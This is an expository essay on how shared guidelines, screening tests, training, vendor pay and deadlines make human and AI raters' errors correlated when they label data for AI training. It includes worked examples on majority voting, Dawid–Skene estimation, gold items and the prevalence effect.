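Checking every item against an outside standard is expensive, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate the raters' accuracy and the true answers together, from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict, and then repeats two calculations:

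1. It estimates how often each rater gives each verdict when the provisional answer is "right" and when it is "wrong".
2. It uses these estimates to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to raters who appear more accurate.

The method repeats its calculations until the answers no longer change. If raters make independent errors, it can improve on a simple majority vote because it gives careful raters more weight than careless ones. It assumes that once an item's true label is known, knowing one rater's verdict doesn't help predict another's. This assumption lets it multiply the probabilities of the separate votes, treating each as new evidence.

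Suppose three raters have learned the same mistaken rule, so they always vote alike and are right on 70 percent of items. Two others work independently and are each right on 90 percent. The three always form the majority, so the method begins by treating their verdict as the truth. By that standard, they are 100 percent accurate. Each of the other two matches them on only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent of items, so these two appear careless and get less weight. Repeating the calculations doesn't change the result. The final labels are 70 percent accurate, although either of the two careful raters alone would have been 90 percent accurate.

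Kohli tested the Dawid–Skene method on the nine AI judges. On MNLI, its labels were 70.7 percent accurate, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote. On a two-answer task, it improved accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent. Weighting the models by their known accuracy barely helped on any dataset. Weights chosen to offset the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7 to 94.1 percent, but lowered it on the two-answer task to 86.2 percent.

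Models that correct for harsh or lenient raters have a similar weakness. They can show that one rater is harsher than another, but not that all of them are too harsh. In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's model, the chance of a higher score depends on the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, as well as on the criterion's difficulty and how the rater uses the scale. The correction changed which systems ranked highest, because some had been scored by unusually severe raters. But if every rater were one unit harsher and every summary one unit better, the model would predict the same scores.

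Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, criticizes methods such as Dawid–Skene for often relying on "strong but untestable assumptions". Nakamura's own correction for human error uses labels from several people and requires that their mistakes don't depend on the true label or the content of the text. Raters misled by a confident tone break that condition. Nakamura proposes testing the condition by having the researcher label a small number of texts.

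### Models that include shared bias

A statistical model can also include a possible shared bias that pushes all the raters toward the same answer. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, designed such a model to decide when to accept a label and when to look for more evidence. Its states cover every combination of whether the current label is correct and whether a shared bias is active.

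Suppose a label says that the longer of two answers is better. Reviewers then support or oppose it, and a bias toward long answers may affect all of them. The model gives the probability that a reviewer supports the label as

- σ(w + d) if it is correct and the bias is active, or σ(w) without the bias;
- σ(−w + d) if it is wrong and the bias is active, or σ(−w) without the bias.

Here w measures how well reviewers distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, d is the strength of the bias, and σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in reward-model training. If w is 1 and d is 2, reviewers support a correct label 73 percent of the time without the bias. With the bias, they support a wrong label just as often, so collecting more reviews can't distinguish the two cases.

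Suppose the label has a 70 percent chance of being correct before review, the bias has a 30 percent chance of being active, and seven of ten reviewers support the label. Treating their votes as independent evidence raises the estimated probability that the label is correct to 99 percent. Allowing for the bias raises it only to 84 percent, and further reviews with the same level of support leave it near there. Yang and colleagues proved that when the bias is active and stronger than the reviewers' ability to recognize a wrong label (d greater than w), assuming independence eventually leads to certainty in the wrong answer.

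Agreement between judgments was uninformative on the deliberately misleading items in LLMBar, a dataset for testing AI judges. Later judgments supported the first one 68.8 percent of the time when it was correct and 68.5 percent when it was wrong. In that case, accepting the first judgment was cheaper than paying for more.

When further reviews won't help, JABER can get a different kind of evidence. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave AI judges background information that could be false. One claim said that *The Hobbit* did not come out on September 21, 1937, when in fact it did. The background gave the date as September 22, so the judges wrongly supported the claim. JABER estimated that their label had a 76 percent chance of being correct, but still passed the claim to another model, which had not seen the background and looked up the evidence itself. That model corrected the label.

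JABER made no errors on the 40 claims in this test, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. That difference is too small to show that JABER is more accurate, and the judges were AI models, not people. Its developers also had to specify the possible biases in advance and estimate their strength from 16 claims with known answers. A bias that nobody thought to include would still look like evidence that the label is correct.

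### Answers that are more popular than expected

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to identify a correct minority answer without knowing the truth. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

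Suppose raters check programs, 70 percent of which work. Of these raters, 90 percent accept a working program and 65 percent accept one with a subtle bug. Suppose also that they know these rates. If a program has such a bug, the majority wrongly accepts it. Raters who accept it think it probably works and predict that about 84 percent of raters will accept it. Those who reject it are less sure that it works and predict 75 percent. The average prediction is about 81 percent, but only 65 percent accept the program. Rejection is therefore more popular than predicted, so the rule correctly selects it.

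The rule works here because every prediction lies between 65 and 90 percent. Raters aren't certain whether the program has a bug, so each one predicts a mixture of the two acceptance rates, 65 percent with a bug and 90 percent without. If the program has a bug, the actual rate is 65 percent, so acceptance is always less popular than predicted.

This works only if raters answer honestly, know roughly how often others accept working and faulty programs, and sensibly treat their own verdict as evidence of which kind they are looking at. The panel must also be large enough to estimate the percentages, which rules out the usual three raters. Finally, faulty programs must get fewer acceptances than working ones, because the votes contain no sign of a bug so well hidden that 90 percent of raters still accept the program.

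Raters who find a problem must also realize that others could miss it. Suppose those who spot the bug think it is obvious and predict that only 10 percent will accept the program, while the others predict 75 percent. The average prediction is then about 52 percent. Since 65 percent actually accept the program, more than predicted, acceptance is now the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule gives the same wrong verdict as the majority.

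## Shared guidelines, screening and training

A developer conveys its view of a good answer to raters through written rules and worked examples, and uses entry tests that admit people who judge as it does. If the developer is wrong about some type of answer, each of these can spread the mistake through the whole pool of raters.

The raters for InstructGPT had shared guidelines, screening and training. OpenAI says it guided them with written instructions, feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that researchers also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. A mistaken reply there could mislead every rater who read it.

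The project's written instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when raters produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. If a user asked for a leaflet claiming that a herbal tea cures flu, careful raters would probably prefer an answer that supplied the leaflet under the training rule, and one that explained that tea doesn't cure flu under the evaluation rule. They could be unanimous both times. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions were clear. Clear instructions prevent misunderstandings, but if a rule is bad, they also make raters apply it more consistently.

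### Examples that people copy

People tend to copy features of worked examples even when the rules never mention those features. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) measured this in 14 datasets that test how well AI models understand language. Crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) wrote the test items, mostly questions, from instructions that contained about eight examples on average. The paper defined each dataset's dominant pattern as the phrase of two or more words that recurred most often in the examples, counting close variants together. On average, 72.7 percent of a dataset's examples followed its dominant pattern, as did 60.5 percent of the items crowdworkers wrote.

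| Dataset | Dominant pattern | Share of examples | Share of collected test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (questions about duration) | "How long is…" | 100% | 87.6% |
| ClariQ | "Are you…", "Would you…", "Do you…" | 72.2% | 89% |
| Quoref | "What is the name…" | 36.4% | 60% |
| HybridQA | "Which is…" | 29.4% | 15.1% |

The task itself could explain some of this overlap, since a question about duration will often begin with "how long". But people can also ask "What is the duration of…", and datasets with similar tasks had different dominant patterns, which matched their own examples. The best evidence is that, in a check on two of the datasets, MC-TACO and Quoref, people used the dominant pattern much less often when the instructions contained no examples.

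On seven of the datasets, smaller models trained on all the data scored 56.4 out of 100 on test items that followed the copied pattern and 52.4 on the rest. A model's score on a test made mostly of such items therefore overstates the model's ability.

Parmar and colleagues studied people writing questions, which is different from judging answers, and a question that begins "how long" is not an error. Raters might still learn unintended lessons from examples in a similar way. If every bad answer in a guideline happens to be short, raters may start to mark down correct one-line answers. The study didn't test this, but its results suggest that developers should check what their examples have in common besides the point they are meant to illustrate.

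### The same items under two task designs

The way a task asks for a judgment can also push people toward particular answers. For *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) collected judgments of how 1,200 pairs of neighboring sentences relate. In one pair, the first sentence describes senators assassinating Caesar and the second describes new civil wars breaking out. The wars could be a result of the killing or simply the next event in the account.

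Pyatkin and colleagues compared two ways of labeling how a pair of sentences is related. For each pair, ten people inserted a linking phrase, such as "consequently" or "in addition". Another ten turned one sentence into a question that the other answered, starting with a fixed phrase such as "What is the result of". The researchers converted both kinds of response to the same set of labels. They found that each design pushed people toward certain relations and brought out some relations better than others. A model trained on labels from one design also had more trouble predicting labels from the other design than labels for a different kind of text.

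The two designs used different workers, 199 for the linking phrases and 43 for the questions, so some of the difference may come from the people. However, Pyatkin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ten new people used the linking-phrase method on the same items and reproduced the first group's choices almost perfectly. Such agreement does not confirm that the labels are right, because new raters who use the same design can also reproduce its bias.

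Many of these differences are not errors. Trained annotators gave more than one label to 47 percent of the 300 pairs from Wikipedia. The experiment is evidence that task design can make a group's judgments more alike, but it doesn't measure how often the shared judgment is wrong.

### Entry tests that select for agreement

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate outputs for InstructGPT. The researchers chose them from a larger group of candidates by four criteria:

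- **Flagging sensitive text:** how often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which prompts and answers were sensitive, with a cutoff of about 75 percent.
- **Ranking answers:** how often the candidate agreed with the researchers' rankings, also with a cutoff of about 75 percent.
- **Writing answers to sensitive prompts:** the score the researchers gave the candidate's answers, with a cutoff of about 6 out of 7.
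- **Knowledge of different groups:** the topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The cutoffs were flexible, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. For three of the four criteria, candidates did well by judging or writing as the researchers thought they should.

Such a test can concentrate an error among the raters who pass it. Suppose researchers wrongly prefer the longer answer in 20 of 100 test comparisons and are right about the other 80. Half the candidates share this preference, and every candidate also makes careless mistakes on 10 percent of the items. Candidates who share the preference match the researchers on about 90 items, so nearly all of them pass a cutoff of 75. The others match on about 74, and only about 44 percent of them pass. The test therefore raises the share of raters with the wrong preference from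 50 to about 70 percent. On comparisons where that preference matters, a majority of three raters is wrong about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the developer had hired at random.

InstructGPT's agreement figures show little sign that screening made raters agree more. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a separate group from the same vendors who hadn't taken the screening test. Agreement also depends on how close the compared answers are, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of screening.

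The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did, which suggests that this result didn't depend on the entry test. OpenAI's researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the raters they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time. The paper treats the small drop as evidence that the models learned preferences that other raters share. But if the instructions had led all five groups to make the same mistake, the models would have predicted that mistake in the remaining group too.

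Some newer tests check knowledge instead of preferences. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), raters judge how well videos explain research papers. Before rating the videos about a paper, they must correctly answer seven of ten background questions on it. A language model drafted the answer key, and the study's co-authors discussed any answers they disagreed with. Such a test seems less likely to select raters who share an error, because background questions usually have answers anyone can check. The pass mark also allows for mistakes in the key, since a candidate who answered every question correctly would still pass if three of the key's answers were wrong.

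It is harder to find out how large AI companies now choose their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that Meta tested candidates for work on its Llama 2 model on reading, writing and alignment with its quality criteria and sensitive-topic guidelines. The survey couldn't establish whether the people who compared answers took this test, and found no similar information in follow-up work.

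Stricter tests can also exclude many people without improving the ratings much. For the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), a collection of recordings labeled by emotion, only 40 percent of candidates passed the first version of the test. The results suggested that the test didn't reliably identify people who could do the task. Adding three harder comparisons to the test improved the data only slightly.

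### Training against errors and training toward a standard

Psychologists have studied rater training since at least the 1940s, mostly for supervisors who evaluate employees. Early programs warned raters about common errors such as leniency (scoring everyone too generously) and halo (giving someone similar scores on every quality because of an overall impression). These programs made scores lower and more varied.

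*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that only three studies before 1981 checked whether rater error training made scores more accurate. None found an improvement, and in the study by Bernardin and Pence (1980), accuracy sometimes fell. Raters had probably learned to give lower scores and to avoid giving the same score twice, regardless of how well the person they were rating had performed.

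Training raters to avoid leniency or halo can introduce new errors. If an answer deserves 6 out of 7 for accuracy, clarity and completeness, a rater trained to avoid leniency may give it three 5s, and one trained to avoid halo may give it a 6, a 5 and a 4. A warning against high scores pushes all raters in the same direction, so they share the resulting error. Errors may be less correlated when raters are warned against similar scores, because one rater might mark down clarity and another completeness.

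In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative called frame-of-reference training, which teaches all raters the same standard for each quality. A trainer explains what kind of performance deserves a 7, a 5 or a 2. Raters then practice on recorded performances, compare their scores, and learn which scores were correct and why.

*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) randomly assigned 108 people to receive error training, frame-of-reference training (which teaches raters a shared standard), both or neither, and then had them rate videotaped performances. Frame-of-reference training raised accuracy. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy, and people who received both were less accurate than those who received only frame-of-reference training.

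Error training teaches raters how a set of scores should look, but they can produce scores that look that way without observing the performance more carefully. Frame-of-reference training connects each score to something the rater can observe.

The training also has to suit the task. In a later experiment, described in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984), 144 students rated videos of managers talking to a difficult employee. Some scored how effective the manager was, and others counted how often the manager did particular things. Learning a common standard of effectiveness made the scores more accurate but not the counts. The counts became more accurate only after training in which students memorized the behaviors to look for. Raters also agreed more when their training matched the task.

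*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined over four times as many studies as a 1994 review and found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, although some measures improve more than others. One of the two most improved measures is the correlation between a rater's scores for several people and experts' scores. This correlation doesn't change if the rater gives everyone one point too few, so it can't detect shared severity. *Rater training*, a study of which parts of the training matter, adds that past studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easier to show an improvement.

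The quality of the experts' scores is also uncertain. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) lists several concerns about such "true scores", including disagreement among the experts. In that paper's data, three experienced graduate students scored each video and then agreed on a final set of scores. If experts share a mistake, the training can teach it to every rater, and the raters' measured accuracy will rise as they learn it.

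### Whether guidelines should make raters alike

Guidelines are meant to make raters alike, because a developer who wants a chatbot to behave consistently can't let every rater use a different standard. Educational testing companies train essay scorers for the same reason. As Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe, these companies train large pools of scorers so thoroughly that a few careless ones do little damage, whereas AI developers often rely on smaller, less trained pools.

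One clause from InstructGPT's final evaluations shows when this uniformity helps. Raters normally had to prefer the more truthful and harmless of two answers, but under this clause they had to choose the more helpful one if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

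Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a camping trip. One answer gives a complete list but also gives the wrong decade for the sleeping bag's invention. The other only says to pack for the weather. Without the clause, some raters would choose the second answer because it contains no false statement. The clause leads them all to choose the list, as the developer wanted.

In another example, the user wants an email asking a bank when it will decide on a loan. One answer is a good email but adds, a little too optimistically, that banks usually reply within a day. The other only says to contact the bank. The exception doesn't cover loan applications, so raters who follow the rule literally choose the useless answer. As in the cough-syrup example, they follow the guideline correctly, but they all make the same error if the standard is what would help the user. The instructions also tell raters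 to use their best judgment, so a few may choose the email. Their votes are evidence that the clause is wrong, and further training to enforce it would remove that evidence.

The clause doesn't mention home repairs. If a user asks how to replace a light switch, a detailed answer might say to turn the switch off first, which can leave a wire inside it live. A shorter one might say to cut the power at the breaker and call an electrician. Raters who don't know about wiring may consider the first answer only slightly less safe. Because the listed domains all involve professional services, these raters may conclude that home repairs are not high stakes and choose the dangerous answer. Raters may judge a case differently when a guideline doesn't cover it, but similar examples and similar gaps in knowledge can lead them to the same judgment.

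A guideline can therefore make a panel more accurate while making its raters' errors more correlated. In the earlier scoring example, with a shared variance of 1 and a personal variance of 4, the average of five raters had an error variance of 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. If a good guideline reduces the personal variance to 1, the panel's error variance falls to 1.2, even though ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the guideline also doubles the shared variance, the panel's error variance rises to 2.2. The panel is then less accurate than it was without the guideline, although each rater is more accurate and the raters agree more.

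### Separately written guidelines

To find errors that come from its guidelines, a developer could have two teams write separate versions independently. Each team would get the same short description of what the ratings are for, then write its own rules, examples and entry test. The developer would randomly assign each prospective rater to one version and have both groups judge some of the same items.

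| Votes within each group | Votes between groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Both groups are right, or both make the same error |
| Agree | Disagree | At least one guideline, example set or entry test is influencing the verdict |
| Disagree | Mixed | The item is hard, ambiguous or a matter of taste |

The second row contains the cases that the developer would miss if all raters used the same guideline. If the question has one right answer, at least one group is unanimously wrong, and the developer needs an outside standard or a careful review to find out which.

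Averaging across the two groups can also reduce error. If all the shared error in the scoring example comes from the guideline, the average of four raters who use one guideline has an error variance of 1 + 4/4 = 2. Splitting the raters evenly between two guidelines with unrelated errors lowers the variance to 1/2 + 4/4 = 1.5, or only to 1.75 if half the guideline error variance comes from beliefs that both teams hold. Knight and Leveson's students made common mistakes even though they worked separately at two universities, so two teams inside one company would probably share some too, though an outside team might share fewer.

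The main drawback of using two guidelines is that labels become less consistent. If each item goes to only one group of raters, its label depends partly on which guideline that group received. A reward model trained on the combined labels may learn to favor cautious loan advice from half the examples and detailed loan advice from the rest, and end up with a compromise that neither team intended. The developer also has to pay for two sets of guidelines and training, and would need a separate answer key for each group to keep giving raters feedback from gold items.

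It is cheaper to give raters different guidelines for only a small sample of items, investigate the disagreements, and then give everyone one corrected guideline. Parmar and colleagues recommend a related method for examples, which is to show each rater a different random selection from a varied and growing collection. Raters still follow the same rules but are less likely to all copy the same accidental pattern.

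Developers can also test a single clause of the guidelines by removing it for a randomly chosen half of the raters. If raters without the clause choose the useful email to the bank and raters with it choose the vague advice, the clause is causing the difference.

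## Shared employers, pay and feedback

Raters who use different guidelines may still have the same employer. The employer decides how long they can spend on each answer, what earns them a bonus and what gets them dismissed, and these rules can lead them all to take the same shortcuts.

### Companies that supply several developers

AI developers hire many of their raters through vendors, which recruit people and assign them to clients' projects. Surge AI supplies training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on Fast Company's reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been clients of Mercor, another large vendor, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as other vendors.

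These vendors are large. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Surge AI says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers.

A developer can also use several vendors. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation of the people who rate Google's AI products. Google hires them through Accenture and GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, and previously used Appen. Workers said GlobalLogic's team of specialist raters grew from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000, before layoffs in 2025 cut its whole rating workforce to about 1,500.

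If a vendor's practices lead its raters to make a particular mistake, several developers could train on that mistake. But developers that share a vendor don't necessarily share raters, since vendors run separate projects for separate clients. Raters may not know which developer they work for. 凤凰网 reports that managers on one Mercor project called the developer only "the client".

Bianet describes full-time employees who rate AI outputs in their spare time, so at least some raters can hold another job. But it is unclear whether vendors generally let their raters work for competitors at the same time, for example by rating for both Surge AI and Mercor.

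### Recruitment, pay and deadlines

Mercor interviews applicants with an AI system. A worker whom 凤凰网 calls Katya had one of these interviews, and her job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Bianet reports that AI interviewers also analyze how people speak, including their pace and how often they say "um". Like the entry tests in the previous section, one interview used for many clients could fill all their panels with similar people. Speaking fluently may also have little to do with judging answers well.

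Pay varies widely. Mercor's website gives an average of $111 an hour, while the company's summary of salary data puts the industry average at $31. GlobalLogic's raters told the Guardian that wages started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for specialists.

Developers' instructions provide some evidence of how carefully raters check answers. Google's guidelines for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, told raters to judge some answers from their "current knowledge or quick web search", without a rigorous fact check. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* notes that one training example involved the dosage of a blood pressure drug. In December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that the Guardian cites, Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they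 understood and note what they didn't know.

The evidence about deadlines comes mostly from workers. One GlobalLogic rater said her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Another said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. A worker at another vendor told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time for each task and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker describes a lower rate of pay for hours beyond the expected number. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union CWA and the group TechEquity, also covers time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics.

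Similar complaints from workers at different companies make it credible that deadlines are tight. But reporters and unions may hear more from dissatisfied workers than from contented ones, so these accounts don't show how common the practices are.

Raters can also lose their work suddenly. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a manager announced a few days later that it was over. Dagens PS repeats a more serious allegation, from an online review, that a company closed a worker's account over cheating, which the worker denies, and left $3,000 unpaid. People who can lose their income without warning may be reluctant to give verdicts that stand out.

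### Pay for matching other raters

None of these accounts describes a bonus for agreeing with the majority. The closest practice is GlobalLogic's "consensus meetings", in which raters who had scored the same case differently had to settle on an answer. One worker said that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the score. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the Guardian that people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway the group. If the developer keeps only the final scores, a rater who gave in will look like one who agreed.

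A bonus for agreement would give raters a reason to hide what they think, even if they never met. In the earlier example of program checking, 70 percent of programs work, and raters accept 90 percent of working programs and 65 percent of those with a subtle bug. Suppose three raters check each program, and each earns $1 for voting with the majority. One rater thinks a program has a bug, but knows from these rates that the chance is only 60 percent.

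If the other two vote honestly, there is a 58 percent chance that both will accept the program and an 8 percent chance that both will reject it. The rater is in the majority unless the other two both vote the opposite way, so accepting the program earns 92 cents on average and rejecting it earns 42 cents. Even a rater who is certain about the bug would earn more by accepting the program (88 cents) than by rejecting it (58 cents).

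If all three raters reason this way, they will accept every program.

| | Honest votes | Votes for the expected majority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 76% | 70% |
| Faulty programs that at least one rater rejects | 73% | 0% |
| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 0.33 | 1 |

The bonus makes the majority somewhat less accurate and also hides the errors. If the raters voted honestly, a developer could find most of the faulty programs by reviewing any that a rater rejected. Because the bonus leads them to agree on everything, a developer who measures quality by agreement would conclude that it had worked.

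The bonus does less harm when mistakes are easy to see. If raters accepted only 20 percent of faulty programs, a rater who thought a program had a bug would earn 79 cents by rejecting it and 50 cents by accepting it, because the others would probably notice the bug too. A bonus for agreement therefore discourages dissent most when mistakes are hard to spot, which is also when dissent is most useful.

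Dismissing people who often disagree with their colleagues creates the same incentive without a bonus.

### Pay for correct answers on gold items

Developers can avoid this problem by paying raters for correct verdicts on gold items, whose answers the developers have fixed in advance, so that a rater's pay doesn't depend on what the other raters think. Suppose the developer mixes gold items in with the other programs and pays $1 for each correct verdict on a gold item. If raters can't tell which items are gold, the rater who sees a 60 percent chance of a bug should expect to earn 60 cents by rejecting the program if it is a gold item, and 40 cents by accepting it.

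This depends on how the developer produces the answer key. If the key comes from an earlier majority vote, raters are again paid for matching the majority. In the example, a vote among a large group would mark every faulty program as working, because 65 percent of raters accept each one. If an expert writes the key and repeats a mistake, raters who notice it will earn more by making it too.

Gold items can also mislead raters even when all the answers in the key are correct. If the items contain only obvious bugs, raters can score well without looking for subtle ones. Raters also learn from gold items how often to expect each answer, which can affect their verdicts on other items.

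### Time limits and quick checks

The GlobalLogic rater whose time fell from 30 minutes to 15 had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Suppose a response that long makes ten factual claims, one of which is false. If reading it takes two minutes and checking each claim takes three, a rater can check nine claims in 30 minutes but only four in 15.

If three raters each check four of ten claims at random, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of them checks the single false claim. If they all check the first four, the chance is only 40 percent. The shorter deadline makes each rater less thorough, and the shared habit of starting at the top means the second and third raters don't catch errors further down that the first missed.

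Raters must judge the remaining claims by features they can see in seconds, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. As in Broomell and Budescu's model, people who rely on related cues reach similar verdicts even if each prefers a different cue. Rules that withhold pay for slow work make this worse, because every extra search puts pay at risk. Some raters may save time by asking a chatbot instead, which creates another common cause of error.

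A rule against skipping unfamiliar topics probably has a similar effect. Raters who know nothing about astrophysics can still tell whether an answer is well organized, so they may all judge it on that basis. The workers' accounts describe deadlines and instructions but don't measure errors, so they don't show how much either one increases the correlation.

### When raters look for something rare

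People who search for something rare tend to miss more of it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how the effect changes panels' judgments and whether different gold items can reduce it. Their participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed a cancerous cell called a blast. A miss is a blast labeled as normal, and a false alarm is a normal cell labeled as a blast.

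Some of this effect is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a cell's appearance is twice as common among blasts as among normal cells. If half of all cells are blasts, a cell that looks this way has a 67 percent chance of being a blast. If only 10 percent are blasts, the chance is 18 percent, so anyone trying to be right as often as possible should call it normal. Everyone who expects blasts to be rare will therefore lean toward calling the same doubtful cells normal.

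Epping and colleagues first reanalyzed laboratory data from university students, who learned what share of the images were blasts before each block. When the share was 10 percent, the average student missed 51.1 percent of the blasts. The researchers then formed panels by drawing one, three, five or seven judgments of each image and taking the majority. Larger panels missed more blasts because the typical student was wrong about blasts more often than right. When 90 percent of the cells were blasts, the same thing happened with false alarms. In most of the less extreme conditions, larger panels made fewer errors of both kinds.

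The second study was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. It randomly divided the platform's users into four groups, and 290 people took part. One third of the images each person saw were gold items, which gave immediate feedback and determined the prizes. The other two thirds were unlabeled images, of which 20 percent were always blasts. The researchers varied two things:

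- Among the gold items, either 20 or 50 percent were blasts.
- Participants either answered yes or no, or gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

When 20 percent of the gold items were blasts, individuals missed about 35 to 40 percent of the blasts in the unlabeled images and mistook about 10 to 15 percent of the normal cells for blasts. When 50 percent were blasts, they missed fewer blasts but mistook more normal cells for them, so the two error rates were much closer. The same happened to the combined judgments of nine people. The mix of gold items therefore changed how raters judged the unlabeled images, even though the share of blasts in those images stayed the same.

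Some of the improvement could come from seeing more blasts rather than from feedback. Increasing the share of blasts among the gold items from 20 to 50 percent also increased their share among all the images a person saw, from 20 to 30 percent.

We can use these error rates to estimate how much correlation the prevalence effect creates. Suppose every rater misses 37.5 percent of blasts and raises false alarms on 12.5 percent of normal cells, and blasts are 20 percent of the images. Even if all blasts are equally hard to recognize, and all normal cells are too, the correlation between raters' errors (ρ) is about 0.07, and nine raters are equivalent to 5.8 independent ones. If the miss and false alarm rates were equal, this source of correlation would disappear. The real correlation is probably higher, because some blasts are harder to recognize than others.

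### Probabilities and recalibration

Asking for probabilities helped the panels even though it didn't clearly make individuals more accurate. A yes-or-no vote counts someone who thinks a blast is almost impossible the same as someone who gives it a 45 percent chance. Averaging probabilities preserves that difference, so a few confident people can outweigh several who are unsure.

Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities with a formula:

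ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. They chose α and β to make the corrected probabilities fit the known answers on gold items. For example, if α and β are both 1, a probability of 35 percent becomes 59 percent, which changes the verdict from normal to blast.

The table shows the results for panels of nine people whose gold items were 20 percent blasts.

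| Judgments combined | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no votes | 28% | Under 3% |
| Probabilities | Between 9% and 28% | Under 3% |
| Probabilities corrected for each person | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Probabilities corrected for each person, then for the panel | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person separately made the misses much worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had seen too few gold items for a stable correction, and that an unstable correction can go too far when blasts are rare. Correcting the panel's average as well as each person's answers worked much better. In one example, panels gave a group of images a 29 to 43 percent chance of being blasts, and about 75 percent of them were. The panels had noticed something unusual about these cells but had given them too low a probability, which the second correction raised.

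The misses also carried over to AI models. An image classifier trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24 percent of the blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. In the 20 percent condition, classifiers trained on the labels with both corrections missed the fewest blasts.

Recalibration can remove a shared error only if raters also make that error on the gold items. It also adjusts all items with the same average probability in the same way. If panels give both normal-looking blasts and odd-looking normal cells a 30 percent chance of being blasts, adjusting that number cannot separate the two.

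### From blood cells to AI outputs

The prevalence effect seems most likely to affect raters who check single answers for rare problems. If 95 percent of a chatbot's medical answers are safe, raters may come to expect safe answers and rate doubtful ones as safe. A developer could include more unsafe answers among the gold items, as the field experiment did with blasts. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring raters' accuracy on a separate set with the normal proportion of each answer.

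The effect probably matters less when raters choose the better of two answers. If the developer randomizes the order, the first answer is better about half the time, so neither choice is rare. A rater may still expect both answers to be factually correct and decide between them by style.

The size of the effect is harder to predict for text. People judge a blood cell mostly by its appearance, but a rater with enough time can look up a claim or run a program. Epping and colleagues warn that the effect may differ in tasks such as content moderation. Their field experiment also set no time limit for each image, so it doesn't test how deadlines and rarity combine.

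Some raters of AI text favor high scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that most of the 15 raters of news summaries rarely used the lower end of the seven-point scale and often gave a 7 for factual accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have deserved those scores, or the raters may have been unable to tell good summaries from slightly worse ones.

### Whether careless answers are random

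If tired or hurried raters answered at random, their mistakes might cancel out. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of answering various prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

Raters counted as more consistent the less their scores varied among prompts about the same kind of harm, relative to prompts chosen at random. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65. Age, education, politics and the other traits examined explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it.

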